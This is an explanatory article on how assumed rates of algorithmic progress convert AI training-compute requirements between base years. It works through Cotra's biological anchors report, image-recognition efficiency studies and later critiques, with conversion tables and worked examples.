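# How assumed rates of algorithmic progress convert AI compute forecasts between 2020, 2022 and 2025

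## From a halving time to a conversion factor

Compute-based forecasting predicts when AI will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a system of that ability, then estimate the year in which a developer could afford it. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (its parameters), example by example, until the network does its task well. Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP here means the total for the whole training run, not a speed. Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP (2.5 × 10^24), according to the research group Epoch AI.

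A compute requirement is the number of FLOP that a system of a given ability would need. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the requirement for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She based her estimate on the computation that human brains and animal evolution perform, and expressed it as the FLOP that training would take with 2020 algorithms. Other forecasts are based on the algorithms of other years, so comparing a 2020 figure with one from 2022 or 2025 requires a conversion. The size of the conversion depends on how fast one thinks algorithms have been improving.

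### Why a requirement carries a date

People keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. Training a language model takes a number of FLOP roughly equal to six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so anything that lets a smaller network or less text do the same job reduces the computation needed. Until 2022, for example, many developers followed a rule that favoured large networks and relatively little text. A new analysis that year showed that both should grow in proportion. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that the new balance, without any change in chips, cut the computation for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

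Other savings come from new network designs, better training procedures and cleaner data. All these savings together are usually called algorithmic progress. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI uses "software progress" instead, because better data may account for most of the gain, but the choice of name doesn't affect the arithmetic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

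A compute requirement therefore needs a base year, just as a sum of money does when adjusting for inflation. The base year is the year whose algorithms the requirement assumes, so "2020-FLOP" are FLOP performed using 2020 algorithms.

The base year is somewhat imprecise. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defines training an advanced system with 2020 algorithms as giving experts from 2020 an enormous amount of compute and roughly two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. A 2020 figure therefore arguably already includes some of what later looks like progress, such as learning how to keep a very large run stable.

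### The formula

Suppose algorithmic progress halves the requirement every H years. After H years it stands at a half, after 2H years at a quarter, and after t years at the original figure divided by

conversion factor = 2^(t/H)

H is the halving time. Many papers use the doubling time of efficiency instead, which is the same number because a job needs half as many FLOPs when each FLOP achieves twice as much.

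Requirements run to such large numbers that forecasters usually work in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten and n OOM are a factor of 10^n. Since the logarithm of 2 to base ten is 0.301, the same conversion reads

conversion in OOM = 0.301 × t/H

Some sources give progress as a yearly multiple and others as a halving time. If the halving time is H years, the multiple is 2^(1/H), and H is 0.301 divided by the base-ten logarithm of the multiple. Progress of 3 times a year is a halving time of 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. A halving time of eight months is 2.83 times a year, and one of two years is 1.41 times a year. The measured factor of 700 over seven years is 2.85 OOM, or about 0.41 OOM a year, which is a halving time of just under nine months.

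Rounding changes the conversion factor more than one would expect. Ho and colleagues' preferred statistical model gives a halving time of 8.4 months, their headline figure is "approximately every 8 months", and Cunningham and colleagues list the same study's result as 3 times a year. Over five years, these figures give factors of about 141, 181 and 243.

The table applies the formula to the gaps that come up most often when people compare forecasts.

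| Halving time | Multiple per year | 2020–2022 | 2022–2025 | 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 1.22 | 1.5 (0.17 OOM) | 1.8 (0.26 OOM) | 2.7 (0.43 OOM) |
| 3 years | 1.26 | 1.6 (0.20 OOM) | 2.0 (0.30 OOM) | 3.2 (0.50 OOM) |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 2.0 (0.30 OOM) | 2.8 (0.45 OOM) | 5.7 (0.75 OOM) |
| 16 months | 1.68 | 2.8 (0.45 OOM) | 4.8 (0.68 OOM) | 13 (1.13 OOM) |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 8.0 (0.90 OOM) | 23 (1.35 OOM) | 181 (2.26 OOM) |

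The halving times of two years or more come from Cotra's report. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured a halving time of sixteen months for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, and Ho and colleagues estimated eight months for language models.

Choosing a halving time anywhere between two and three and a half years makes little difference, since the factor over five years stays between 2.7 and 5.7. Shortening the halving time from two years to eight months adds 1.5 OOM, a factor of 32. That disagreement seems tolerable next to the range in Cotra's compute estimates, where the median for one family runs from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP depending on a single uncertain input. It matters more for forecasting dates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the compute budgets of notable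 models grew by about 4.1 times a year. At that pace, developers need about two and a half years to grow their budgets 32-fold.

An error of one month also matters more when the halving time is short. Shortening a two-year halving time by one month raises the five-year factor from 5.7 to 6.1, while shortening an eight-month halving time by one month raises it from 181 to 380.

### One requirement, there and back

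One of Cotra's central estimates is for a neural network with somewhat more processing power than a human brain, on tasks where it takes between 15 minutes and 12 days of activity to find out whether a change to the network helped. Epoch AI's summary of her report puts the centre of that estimate at about 3e34 FLOP, measured in 2020-FLOP.

The figure of 3e34 is restated in 2025-FLOP by dividing it by a conversion factor, which depends on the assumed halving time. A two-year halving time gives a factor of about 5.7 and a result of about 5e33 2025-FLOP. An eight-month halving time gives a factor of about 181 and a result of about 1.7e32. Both results assume that transformative AI is equally hard to build, so they differ by a factor of 32 only because of the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

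Multiplying a 2025-FLOP figure by the conversion factor turns it back into 2020-FLOP, so 5e33 times 5.7 gives about the original 3e34. This works only if both conversions assume the same halving time, so others can use a converted requirement only if they know which halving time it assumed. Suppose a writer publishes the 5e33 figure after assuming a halving time of two years, and a reader who believes in eight months converts it back. The reader gets nearly 1e36 2020-FLOP and may conclude that the writer is far more pessimistic than Cotra, when the writer copied her number.

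### Dividing requirements, multiplying budgets

A forecaster can also apply algorithmic progress to the compute budget instead of the requirement, leaving the requirement in 2020-FLOP and converting a later budget into those units. The converted budget is called effective compute, which is physical FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to the base year. Davidson illustrates this by saying that one FLOP with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten with 2020 software. Taken literally, that implies a halving time of about 18 months.

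Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and by their measurement each FLOP did 25 times as much by the end of that period. They multiplied the two figures to get 7.5 million-fold growth, since developers had more FLOP and also got more out of each one. Hernandez and Brown warned that this was the more speculative part of their paper. Their comparison was with someone in 2018 who scales up a 2012 method with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

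Whether one divides the requirement or multiplies the budget is a matter of taste, since both express one condition:

budget × factor ≥ requirement in 2020-FLOP

is the same as

budget ≥ requirement in 2020-FLOP ÷ factor

At a two-year halving time, a 2025 budget of 1e27 physical FLOP is worth 5.7e27 2020-FLOP, which falls short of the 3e34 requirement by a factor of about five million. Converting the requirement instead lowers it to 5e33, and the 1e27 budget falls short by the same factor. Converting both the budget and the requirement is an error because it counts the same algorithmic progress twice. At an eight-month halving time, the conversion factor is 181, so converting both makes the target look 33,000 times closer when it is only 181 times closer.

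Forecasting models mostly use effective compute because it combines all the growing factors into one quantity. Davidson writes the effective compute of the largest training run as software quality times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent. Because these factors multiply, their growth rates in OOMs add. For illustration, 0.3 OOM a year from algorithms and 0.5 from hardware and spending make 0.8 OOM a year.

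An interactive forecast that Epoch AI published in 2023 has the same structure. In it, transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year when the product of algorithmic progress, investment and FLOP per dollar exceeds a fixed requirement. The base year is ambiguous, because the notes describe the requirement as one for 2023 algorithms, while the formula for progress starts counting in 2022. At the model's central historical rate of 0.4 OOM a year, that one-year difference amounts to a factor of 2.5. The model's other uncertainties are much larger, but the ambiguity will still affect any comparison of this requirement with another forecast.

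### When the rate changes

If progress ran at one rate for some years and another rate afterwards, the OOM of each period add up:

conversion in OOM = 0.301 × (t₁/H₁ + t₂/H₂ + …)

If the halving time was two years from 2020 to 2022 and eight months from 2022 to 2025, the first period contributes 0.30 OOM and the second 1.35, for a total of 1.66, or a factor of about 45. The 3e34 2020-FLOP in the example then become 6.6e32 2025-FLOP.

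The rate in OOM per year is the quantity to average, because it accumulates over time. Averaging the halving times instead, weighted by years, gives 1.2 years here, and the simple formula then gives a factor of 18 rather than 45.

### What a single factor takes for granted

Dividing by a single conversion factor assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress was constant between the two years and is the same for every task and at every scale of computation.

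Estimates of algorithmic progress often assume a constant rate rather than establish one. Ho and colleagues assumed steady exponential improvement and estimated its speed from models published between 2012 and 2023. The piecewise formula is one way to relax this assumption. Epoch AI's interactive forecast uses another, a ceiling on total progress that growth approaches but never passes. The ceiling's middle value is about five orders of magnitude above the starting year's level, so it matters over decades but hardly at all over five years.

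The assumption about scale is harder to repair. A single factor implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers progress from test scores, makes this assumption in its main estimate but acknowledges that large runs may gain more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single factor with a function f(C), so that if the old method needs C FLOP, the new one needs C/f(C). In their small experiments, the gain from replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. This is a problem for the worked example, because its requirement of 3e34 FLOP is ten OOM above PaLM's training run and no one has measured f anywhere near that scale.

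Halving times vary by task. Hernandez and Brown found one of 16 months in image recognition but six months in one comparison of translation systems. Neither is the rate for transformative AI, and forecasters disagree on which way to adjust. Epoch AI cut the rate from computer vision by about a third, the median answer in a poll of its staff. Hernandez and Brown suspected that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than after it, which would be a reason to raise the rate. Data can't easily settle the dispute, because measuring a halving time requires two systems that reach the same level of performance in different years.

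## The image-recognition measurements

The 16-month halving time comes from image recognition, where researchers had long shared a common test called ImageNet. It is a collection of labelled photographs, about 1.28 million of them for training, and a program has to name what each one shows. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did so well on the test that it set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, found that by 2019 a network could be trained to AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation. Cotra started from their figure in her 2020 report and then assumed slower progress.

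### Matching AlexNet with less computation

Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, which means that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. They trained public versions of 15 networks, mostly with standard settings. For each one they noted how many passes through the training photographs (epochs) it needed to match AlexNet. The computation follows from a simple product:

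training FLOP ∝ FLOP per photograph × photographs per epoch × epochs

EfficientNet's developers supplied the figures for that network, the sixteenth. Only six of the 16 networks ever held the record for least computation, and the 16-month trend describes those six. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of the records.

| Network | Date | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving per epoch | Total saving |
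|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much computation as AlexNet on each photograph, but it needed only 8 epochs where AlexNet needed 90.

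As a check on the halving time, the 44-fold saving between the first and last networks is 5.46 halvings in 84 months, or one every 15.4 months. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all six savings gives about 15.8 months. The choice makes little difference to a conversion, because the five-year factor is 15 with the first figure and 14 with the second.

The measurement is less certain than the arithmetic. AlexNet gained only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy in the last third of its training. If its creators had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold saving, and the halving time would be 17 months. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, had a bigger effect. Hernandez and Brown lowered it smoothly for the newer networks they trained and in sudden steps for AlexNet, as its creators had done. The smooth schedule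 often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold while barely changing final accuracy. At the rate they found, that gain equals 16 to 32 months of progress.

### What a fixed target leaves out

Measuring progress against a fixed performance target shows how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, where better algorithms let developers build more capable systems. Nobody has yet trained the systems that Cotra's requirement describes, so a catch-up rate is at best a stand-in for the rate her forecast needs.

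The trend starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet's creators contributed. Hernandez and Brown thought this omission was large. They guessed that simply scaling up an early game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation or more.

The target is also low, which favours networks that learn the easy part of the task with little computation. ResNet-50, a 2015 design, reached 92.8% in Hernandez and Brown's training runs, against 88.0% for GoogLeNet, but it needed about twice GoogLeNet's computation to reach the 79.1% target. VGG-11 finished almost eight points above AlexNet but used more computation than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The measurement doesn't count accuracy above the target, however hard that accuracy would have been to reach with the older methods.

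The 44-fold figure covers only EfficientNet's final training run, not the automated search that helped produce its design. It also excludes savings from less precise arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. Those savings make training less expensive, but they belong with hardware in a forecast that already counts FLOP per dollar.

Hernandez and Brown also tried a higher target, ResNet-50's accuracy. EfficientNet reached it with a tenth of the computation, and they reported a halving time of 17 months, which they found surprisingly close to the 16 months for the lower target. The published figures are not quite consistent. A tenfold saving over the four years they give implies a halving time of 14 months, and the computation figures in OpenAI's list differ by a factor of 23, not 10. A comparison of only two networks is also weak evidence that the halving time doesn't depend on how high the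 target is.

### Translation and games

Outside image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found much faster progress. The halving times in this table follow from the savings and periods they report.

| Task | Older system → newer system | Saving | Period | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq → Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6.1 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT → Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 3.8 months |
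| Go | AlphaGo Zero → AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five → its retrained version | 5 | 2 months | 26 days |

Each row compares only two systems. Both translation rows use the same transformer as the newer system, so they mostly reflect that one invention. The 61-fold figure compares the roughly 4e19 FLOP used to train Seq2Seq with the compute the transformer had used when it overtook Seq2Seq, a fifth of the way through a training run of 3.3e18 FLOP.

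The Dota figure is the weakest. The game's publisher changed its rules roughly every two weeks while OpenAI Five trained, and adapting to the changes took computation that the retrained version didn't need. The period is also uncertain. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same research, gives it as three months, which would make the halving time 39 days. A 26-day halving time extended over five years gives an absurd factor of about 10^21. Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go and Dota results describe one group's work over a short time and shouldn't be read like the trends in vision and translation.

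The translation result deserves more weight because it spans three years and the work of different teams, but it can't show whether translation improved steadily or in one large jump.

### A model fitted to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, compiled published results for 124 networks instead of retraining them. For each network, they recorded its ImageNet accuracy, year, number of training images and estimated training computation. They kept at most three networks from any one paper.

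These networks differ in both age and computation, so a statistical model can try to separate the two. If a 2020 network does better than a 2015 network that used equally many FLOP and images, the model attributes the difference to algorithms. At the centre of Erdil and Besiroglu's model is a measure of effective compute:

C = constant + a × (year − 2012) + b × ln(training FLOP)

A higher C means higher predicted accuracy, and a similar expression covers the training images. One year of algorithmic progress adds a to the total, and doubling the computation adds b × ln 2. Doubling the computation therefore adds as much as b × ln 2 / a years of algorithmic progress.

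Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a at 0.159 and b at 0.154, which gives a halving time of about 8 months. Their headline figure of 8.95 months is an average over many refits to resampled data, a standard way to estimate uncertainty. The average is higher because some refits gave very long halving times.

The 95% interval is wide, running from 3.55 to 25.4 months, so the five-year factor could be anywhere from about 5 to about 120,000. More than half of the networks shared the same training images, so the results provide little evidence about how much extra images contribute. Several quite different sets of coefficients also fitted the data almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too little data to estimate a changing one, and they cautioned against reading their result as evidence that the rate had been constant.

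### Why nine months and not sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu's main explanation for the gap is the low target. Older networks can reach an easy target with a modest increase in computation, so the saving from better algorithms looks small. At a very hard target, an old design might need an almost unlimited amount, and the saving looks enormous. They illustrated this with halving times from their own analysis, now using top-1 accuracy, which counts only a network's single best guess:

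| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The accuracy target clearly matters near the top of the range. But at AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%, the table implies a halving time of between 7 and 8 months. This is still less than half of Hernandez and Brown's figure, so a low target can't fully explain the difference.

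Erdil and Besiroglu also point to better software for running chips. When someone retrains an old network today, modern libraries help it too, so comparing retrained networks misses that improvement. This reason is weaker than it first appears, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and faster libraries don't reduce that count. It can apply only where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred the FLOP from hours of chip time, often assuming that chips ran at 30% of their top speed. If later teams ran their chips at more than 30%, their networks used more FLOP than estimated, and their algorithms look more efficient than they were.

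The choice of networks differs too. Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained copies and networks designed by automated search. This rule appears to exclude EfficientNet, the endpoint of the 44-fold trend.

Chance may account for the rest of the difference. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that 16 months lies inside the newer study's interval. Forecasters who adopted the nine-month figure did not always use so wide a range. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* used an 80% range of 0.244 to 0.775 OOM a year, or halving times of about 15 to 5 months, which just excludes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

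### Two factors from one field

Between 2020 and 2025, a 16-month halving time reduces the compute required by a factor of about 13, and a nine-month halving time reduces it by a factor of about 100. Cotra's 3e34 2020-FLOP becomes 2.2e33 2025-FLOP at the slower rate and 2.9e32 at the faster one. Both conversions extrapolate beyond the data. Hernandez and Brown's trend ends in May 2019. OpenAI invited others to submit new records, but its list had gained none after EfficientNet when OpenAI last changed it in June 2020. Erdil and Besiroglu published in 2022, so their data can't cover the years after that.

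The gap between older and newer forecasts reflects a change in method more than a difference between vision and language. Going from a halving time of 16 months to the eight months estimated for language models adds 1.13 OOM over five years, and changing the method within image recognition accounts for 0.88 of that. Ho and colleagues adapted Erdil and Besiroglu's method to language, and their estimate falls inside the vision interval. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools estimates from both fields with others and arrives at a rate equivalent to a nine-month halving time.

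The rate of progress may still vary by field, since the three-year translation comparison, which also used a fixed target, showed much faster progress than the image comparison.

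## The 2020 biological anchors report

Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, and circulated it as a draft in 2020. Nobody had built a transformative model, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and chose six biological quantities, her "anchors", that might indicate how much computation training such a model would take. She left a 10% chance that training would take more computation than any of the anchors implies. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

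To turn the anchors' requirements into dates, she also had to forecast the price of computation, developers' willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress.

### From 16 months to two years or more

Cotra distinguished steady, incremental improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. Only incremental improvement has a halving time, so only it gives a conversion factor.

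Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition. Their paper also includes a longer record for commercial software that solves optimization problems, such as scheduling, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, the time this software needed for a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, which compounds to a speedup of nearly 700,000-fold over the 21 years.

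The only other systematic study she knew of was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She chose not to examine it in detail because most of it was written before the boom in neural networks and covered other kinds of software, and because its results were hard to restate as computation saved on a fixed task. Instead she relied on Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report and knew Grace's findings. He thought they fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months. Over five years, a halving time of 13 months reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 25, while one of 36 months reduces it by a factor of about 3.

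She then lengthened these figures for three reasons. Image recognition and optimization are narrow problems with clear scores, which large groups of researchers can work directly on improving. Nobody has a transformative model to test, so any savings have to come indirectly, as when a trick that helps image classifiers or language models also helps the bigger system. A transformative task may also combine several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and control of movement, and halving the compute it requires could then take progress on each of them.

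Cotra also observed that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters, had been used for decades without becoming dramatically better at learning from few examples. She thought a transformative model would need this ability, among others.

The resulting halving times ranged from 2 to 3.5 years, or 1.5 to 2.6 times the image-recognition figure. She gave no formula for the adjustment and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in it. She expected many readers to change her numbers and said some would reasonably prefer a faster rate. She also said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

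### Six anchors, six sets of assumptions

Cotra gave each anchor its own halving time and its own limit on total improvement between 2020 and 2100. The weights in the table are her probabilities that each anchor is roughly right.

| Anchor | What the estimate rests on | Weight | 2020 median (FLOP) | Halving time | Maximum improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 5% | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
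| Short horizon | A brain-scale network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 20% | 1e31 | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | A brain-scale network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3e33 | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Medium horizon | A brain-scale network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3e34 | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Long horizon | A brain-scale network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% | 1e38 | 2 years | 4 OOM |
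| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 1e41 | 2 years | 5 OOM |

The pattern arises because the lifetime anchor implies that 2020 algorithms were already not far from the efficiency of a human child, so there is little left to gain and each gain is hard. The evolution anchor instead implies that they were very inefficient. Her distribution therefore narrows over time, with the medians of the two anchors 13 OOM apart in 2020 and 10 in 2100.

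She also gave a 2100 value for each median, and five of the six agree with the limits. The exception is the short-horizon anchor, which she projected would fall from 1e31 to 3e29, about 1.5 OOM instead of 2. Rounding may explain the difference, since a 2020 median nearer 3e31 would give a drop of 2 OOM. Epoch AI's summary puts the centre of that anchor higher still, at about 1e32.

Because the halving times differ, no single factor converts the whole report from 2020-FLOP to 2025-FLOP. The next table gives the factor for each anchor and the approximate year in which progress would reach the limit, counting from the start of 2020 and treating the limit as a hard stop.

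| Anchor | 2020–2025 factor | Median in 2025-FLOP | Limit reached at the report's rate | Limit reached at 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2.7 | 3.7e27 | 2043 | mid-2024 |
| Short horizon | 3.2 | 3.2e30 | 2040 | mid-2024 |
| Genome | 3.2 | 9.4e32 | 2050 | mid-2026 |
| Medium horizon | 5.7 | 5.3e33 | 2040 | mid-2026 |
| Long horizon | 5.7 | 1.8e37 | 2047 | late 2028 |
| Evolution | 5.7 | 1.8e40 | 2053 | early 2031 |

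Using her weights, the average for the whole distribution is 0.65 OOM, a factor of about 4.5, or progress of about 1.35 times a year.

### What the limits do

The limits matter only from about 2040 onwards at Cotra's own rates, but almost immediately at a halving time of eight months. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors would then have reached their limits by mid-2024, so their factor for 2020–2025 would be 100, not the 181 that the formula gives.

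Shortening the halving time without changing the limits therefore only makes the same total improvement arrive earlier. With an eight-month halving time, the medium-horizon anchor's compute requirement is 1.5 OOM lower than the report's in 2025 and 2 OOM lower in mid-2026. The gap then shrinks to zero by 2040.

A rough calculation for the same anchor shows what this does to dates. She assumed that in 2025 a developer would spend $1 billion on a training run at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4e26 FLOP. With prices halving every 2.5 years and spending doubling every two years, affordable compute grows by 0.27 OOM a year. It reaches 3e31 FLOP, the lowest that the requirement can go, in about 2043. By then the requirement has hit its limit whether the halving time is two years or eight months, so the faster rate doesn't change the date at all. Removing the limit and keeping her two-year halving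 time gains only about a year. Changing both brings the date forward to about 2033. (The calculation leaves out her ceiling on spending, 1% of the largest economy's output, which would push the later dates back slightly.)

Early in the debate over the report, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its best-known critics, wrote a dialogue with an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy. As Alexander retells it, the spokesman replies that the model has a term for algorithmic progress, that the results aren't very sensitive to it, and that a sceptic may set it as high as he likes. The limits make the results largely insensitive to that term for dates after 2040.

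Cotra argued persuasively for the order of the limits but gave little reason for their size. Optimization software gained almost 6 OOM in 21 years, more than she allowed any anchor in 80 years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2.85 OOM in seven years. Matching GPT-2 is far from a transformative task, and a training run for a transformative task might have less waste to remove. Still, these gains make a limit of 2 or 3 OOM look low.

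The halving times also leave out a reduction in training compute that she expected. Training on a task takes less compute if a developer can give the network feedback sooner, for example by having people rate single steps instead of waiting for the outcome. She thought such methods would take years to develop and were more likely to shorten the horizon to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would shift probability towards the shorter horizons over time. The short-horizon median is 3.5 OOM lower than the medium-horizon median, a larger reduction than the medium-horizon anchor allows for all algorithmic progress.

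### The five years before the spreadsheet starts

Cotra calculated her dates in a spreadsheet that runs from 2025 to 2100. According to Epoch AI, it starts in 2025 because she expected training budgets to grow very fast until then and more slowly afterwards. The spreadsheet also starts applying the halving times in 2025. One row is for how many orders of magnitude each requirement has already moved by 2025, relative to the distribution imported into the sheet. Progress between 2020 and 2025 belongs in that row, and the entry for the medium-horizon anchor should be about −0.75.

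The row contains zeros in Cotra's blank template, but that alone is weak evidence because the template's entries are clearly placeholders. It gives every anchor the same weight and allows no improvement at all. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* provides better evidence. For it, Hadshar ran a later copy of the model with other people's forecasts of prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and took the rest from Cotra. That copy has Cotra's real weights and limits, and the row still contains zeros, so Cotra's own best-guess version probably had zeros there too. If so, the 2020–2025 factor in her calculation was 1, even though her text implies factors of 2.7 to 5.7.

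In the same copy, the probability that every anchor is too low falls from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100. This is presumably how the model accounts for breakthroughs.

The missing five years hardly affect her dates. In the rough calculation above, they move the medium-horizon date from about 2043 to about 2044. With an eight-month halving time and no limit, they would delay it by about three years. They do matter to anyone quoting her requirement for 2025, because her written assumptions give 5.3e33 FLOP for the medium-horizon anchor, while the spreadsheet, with zeros in that row, uses 3e34.

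### A forecasting tournament's rate

Hadshar used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. In one question, participants forecast how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved since AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. The superforecasters' median answers imply that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years between those dates, equivalent to a factor of 8.7 over five years.

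The 1.6-year halving time implies faster progress than any of Cotra's rates, but it isn't independent evidence against them. Most members of at least one team extended Hernandez and Brown's trend. One extrapolation of the 44-fold gain gave 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030, a halving time of about 15 months. Others expected progress to slow, because researchers had turned to building very large models or because an image classifier needs some minimum amount of computation. The 1.6 years is roughly the old trend adjusted for a slowdown.

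Hadshar gives further reasons why the figures are hard to compare. The tournament's question covered one narrow task over six years, while the report's rates cover a transformative task over 75 years and differ by anchor. To adjust for the difference in task, Hadshar estimated that Cotra had lengthened her source figures by a factor of 1.7 and applied the same multiplier to the tournament's halving time. This raised it to 2.72 years and barely changed the model's results.

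The rate made little difference in this version of the model because the model kept the limits on total improvement. Starting in 2025, the medium-horizon anchor reaches its limit in about 2041 at the faster rate and 2052 at the slower one, and the evolution anchor reaches its limit by about 2070. The superforecasters expected much slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of computing than Cotra did, so the model's median date with their forecasts was around 2090, long after every anchor had reached its limit at either rate.

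### Critics, and the case for caution

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model's elaborate structure mostly restated one assumption, that Moore's Law (the long-running fall in the price of computing) would continue. Nostalgebraist mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing, complaining that Cotra had based her forecast of it on a single paper about image classifiers and had spent her time on the wrong things (quoted in Alexander 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*). The claim about a single paper is only slightly unfair, because the record for optimization software came from the same paper and Cotra had Grace's results second-hand.

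Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, revised the report's assumptions in more detail. He called the report the canonical model and replaced its halving times with 1.3 to 1.6 years, which gives a factor of 9 to 14 from 2020 to 2025. His median date was about 2036, compared with about 2052 in the original.

Most of that difference probably comes from Hobbhahn's assumption of a much smaller network rather than from algorithms. He put the network's processing power half an OOM below the brain's, while Cotra put it one OOM above. In Cotra's formula for the neural-network anchors, the training requirement is proportional to processing power multiplied by the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, and she assumed that parameters rise in proportion to processing power. A network 1.5 OOM smaller therefore needs about 2.7 OOM less training computation.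 Shortening a two-year halving time to 1.45 years, the middle of Hobbhahn's range, lowers the 2036 requirement by less than 1 OOM.

Hobbhahn also criticized Cotra for giving each anchor a single fixed halving time, even though her compute requirements span more than 20 orders of magnitude. He thought the halving times should be distributions that change over time. In late 2023 he added that even his most aggressive version, with a median of about 2032, looked too slow, and he moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

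In August 2022 Cotra published *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her median from 2050 to 2040. The new date doesn't by itself imply faster algorithmic progress, and Hadshar, writing after the update, still gives her halving times as 2 to 3.5 years. Cotra's reasons for the earlier date included a lower bar for what counts as transformative and more weight on short horizons. She had also become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which pushed towards a later date. She raised her estimate of the computation a dollar would buy in 2025 from 4e17 to 3.8e18 FLOP, because she had based the old figure on an ageing chip, on rental prices that large companies don't pay, and on chips that sat idle two thirds of the time. This revision adds almost 1 OOM, more than any of her 2020–2025 conversion factors, but it changes how many FLOP a dollar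 buys, not what each FLOP achieves.

In 2026, Alexander found that the report had been roughly right about spending and hardware prices but badly wrong about algorithms, which had improved by about 200% a year, not the roughly 30% it assumed. He argues that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. But the recalculation he relies on used Davidson's later model. In Cotra's spreadsheet, a faster rate would have changed the forecast much less unless someone had also raised its limits on total algorithmic progress.

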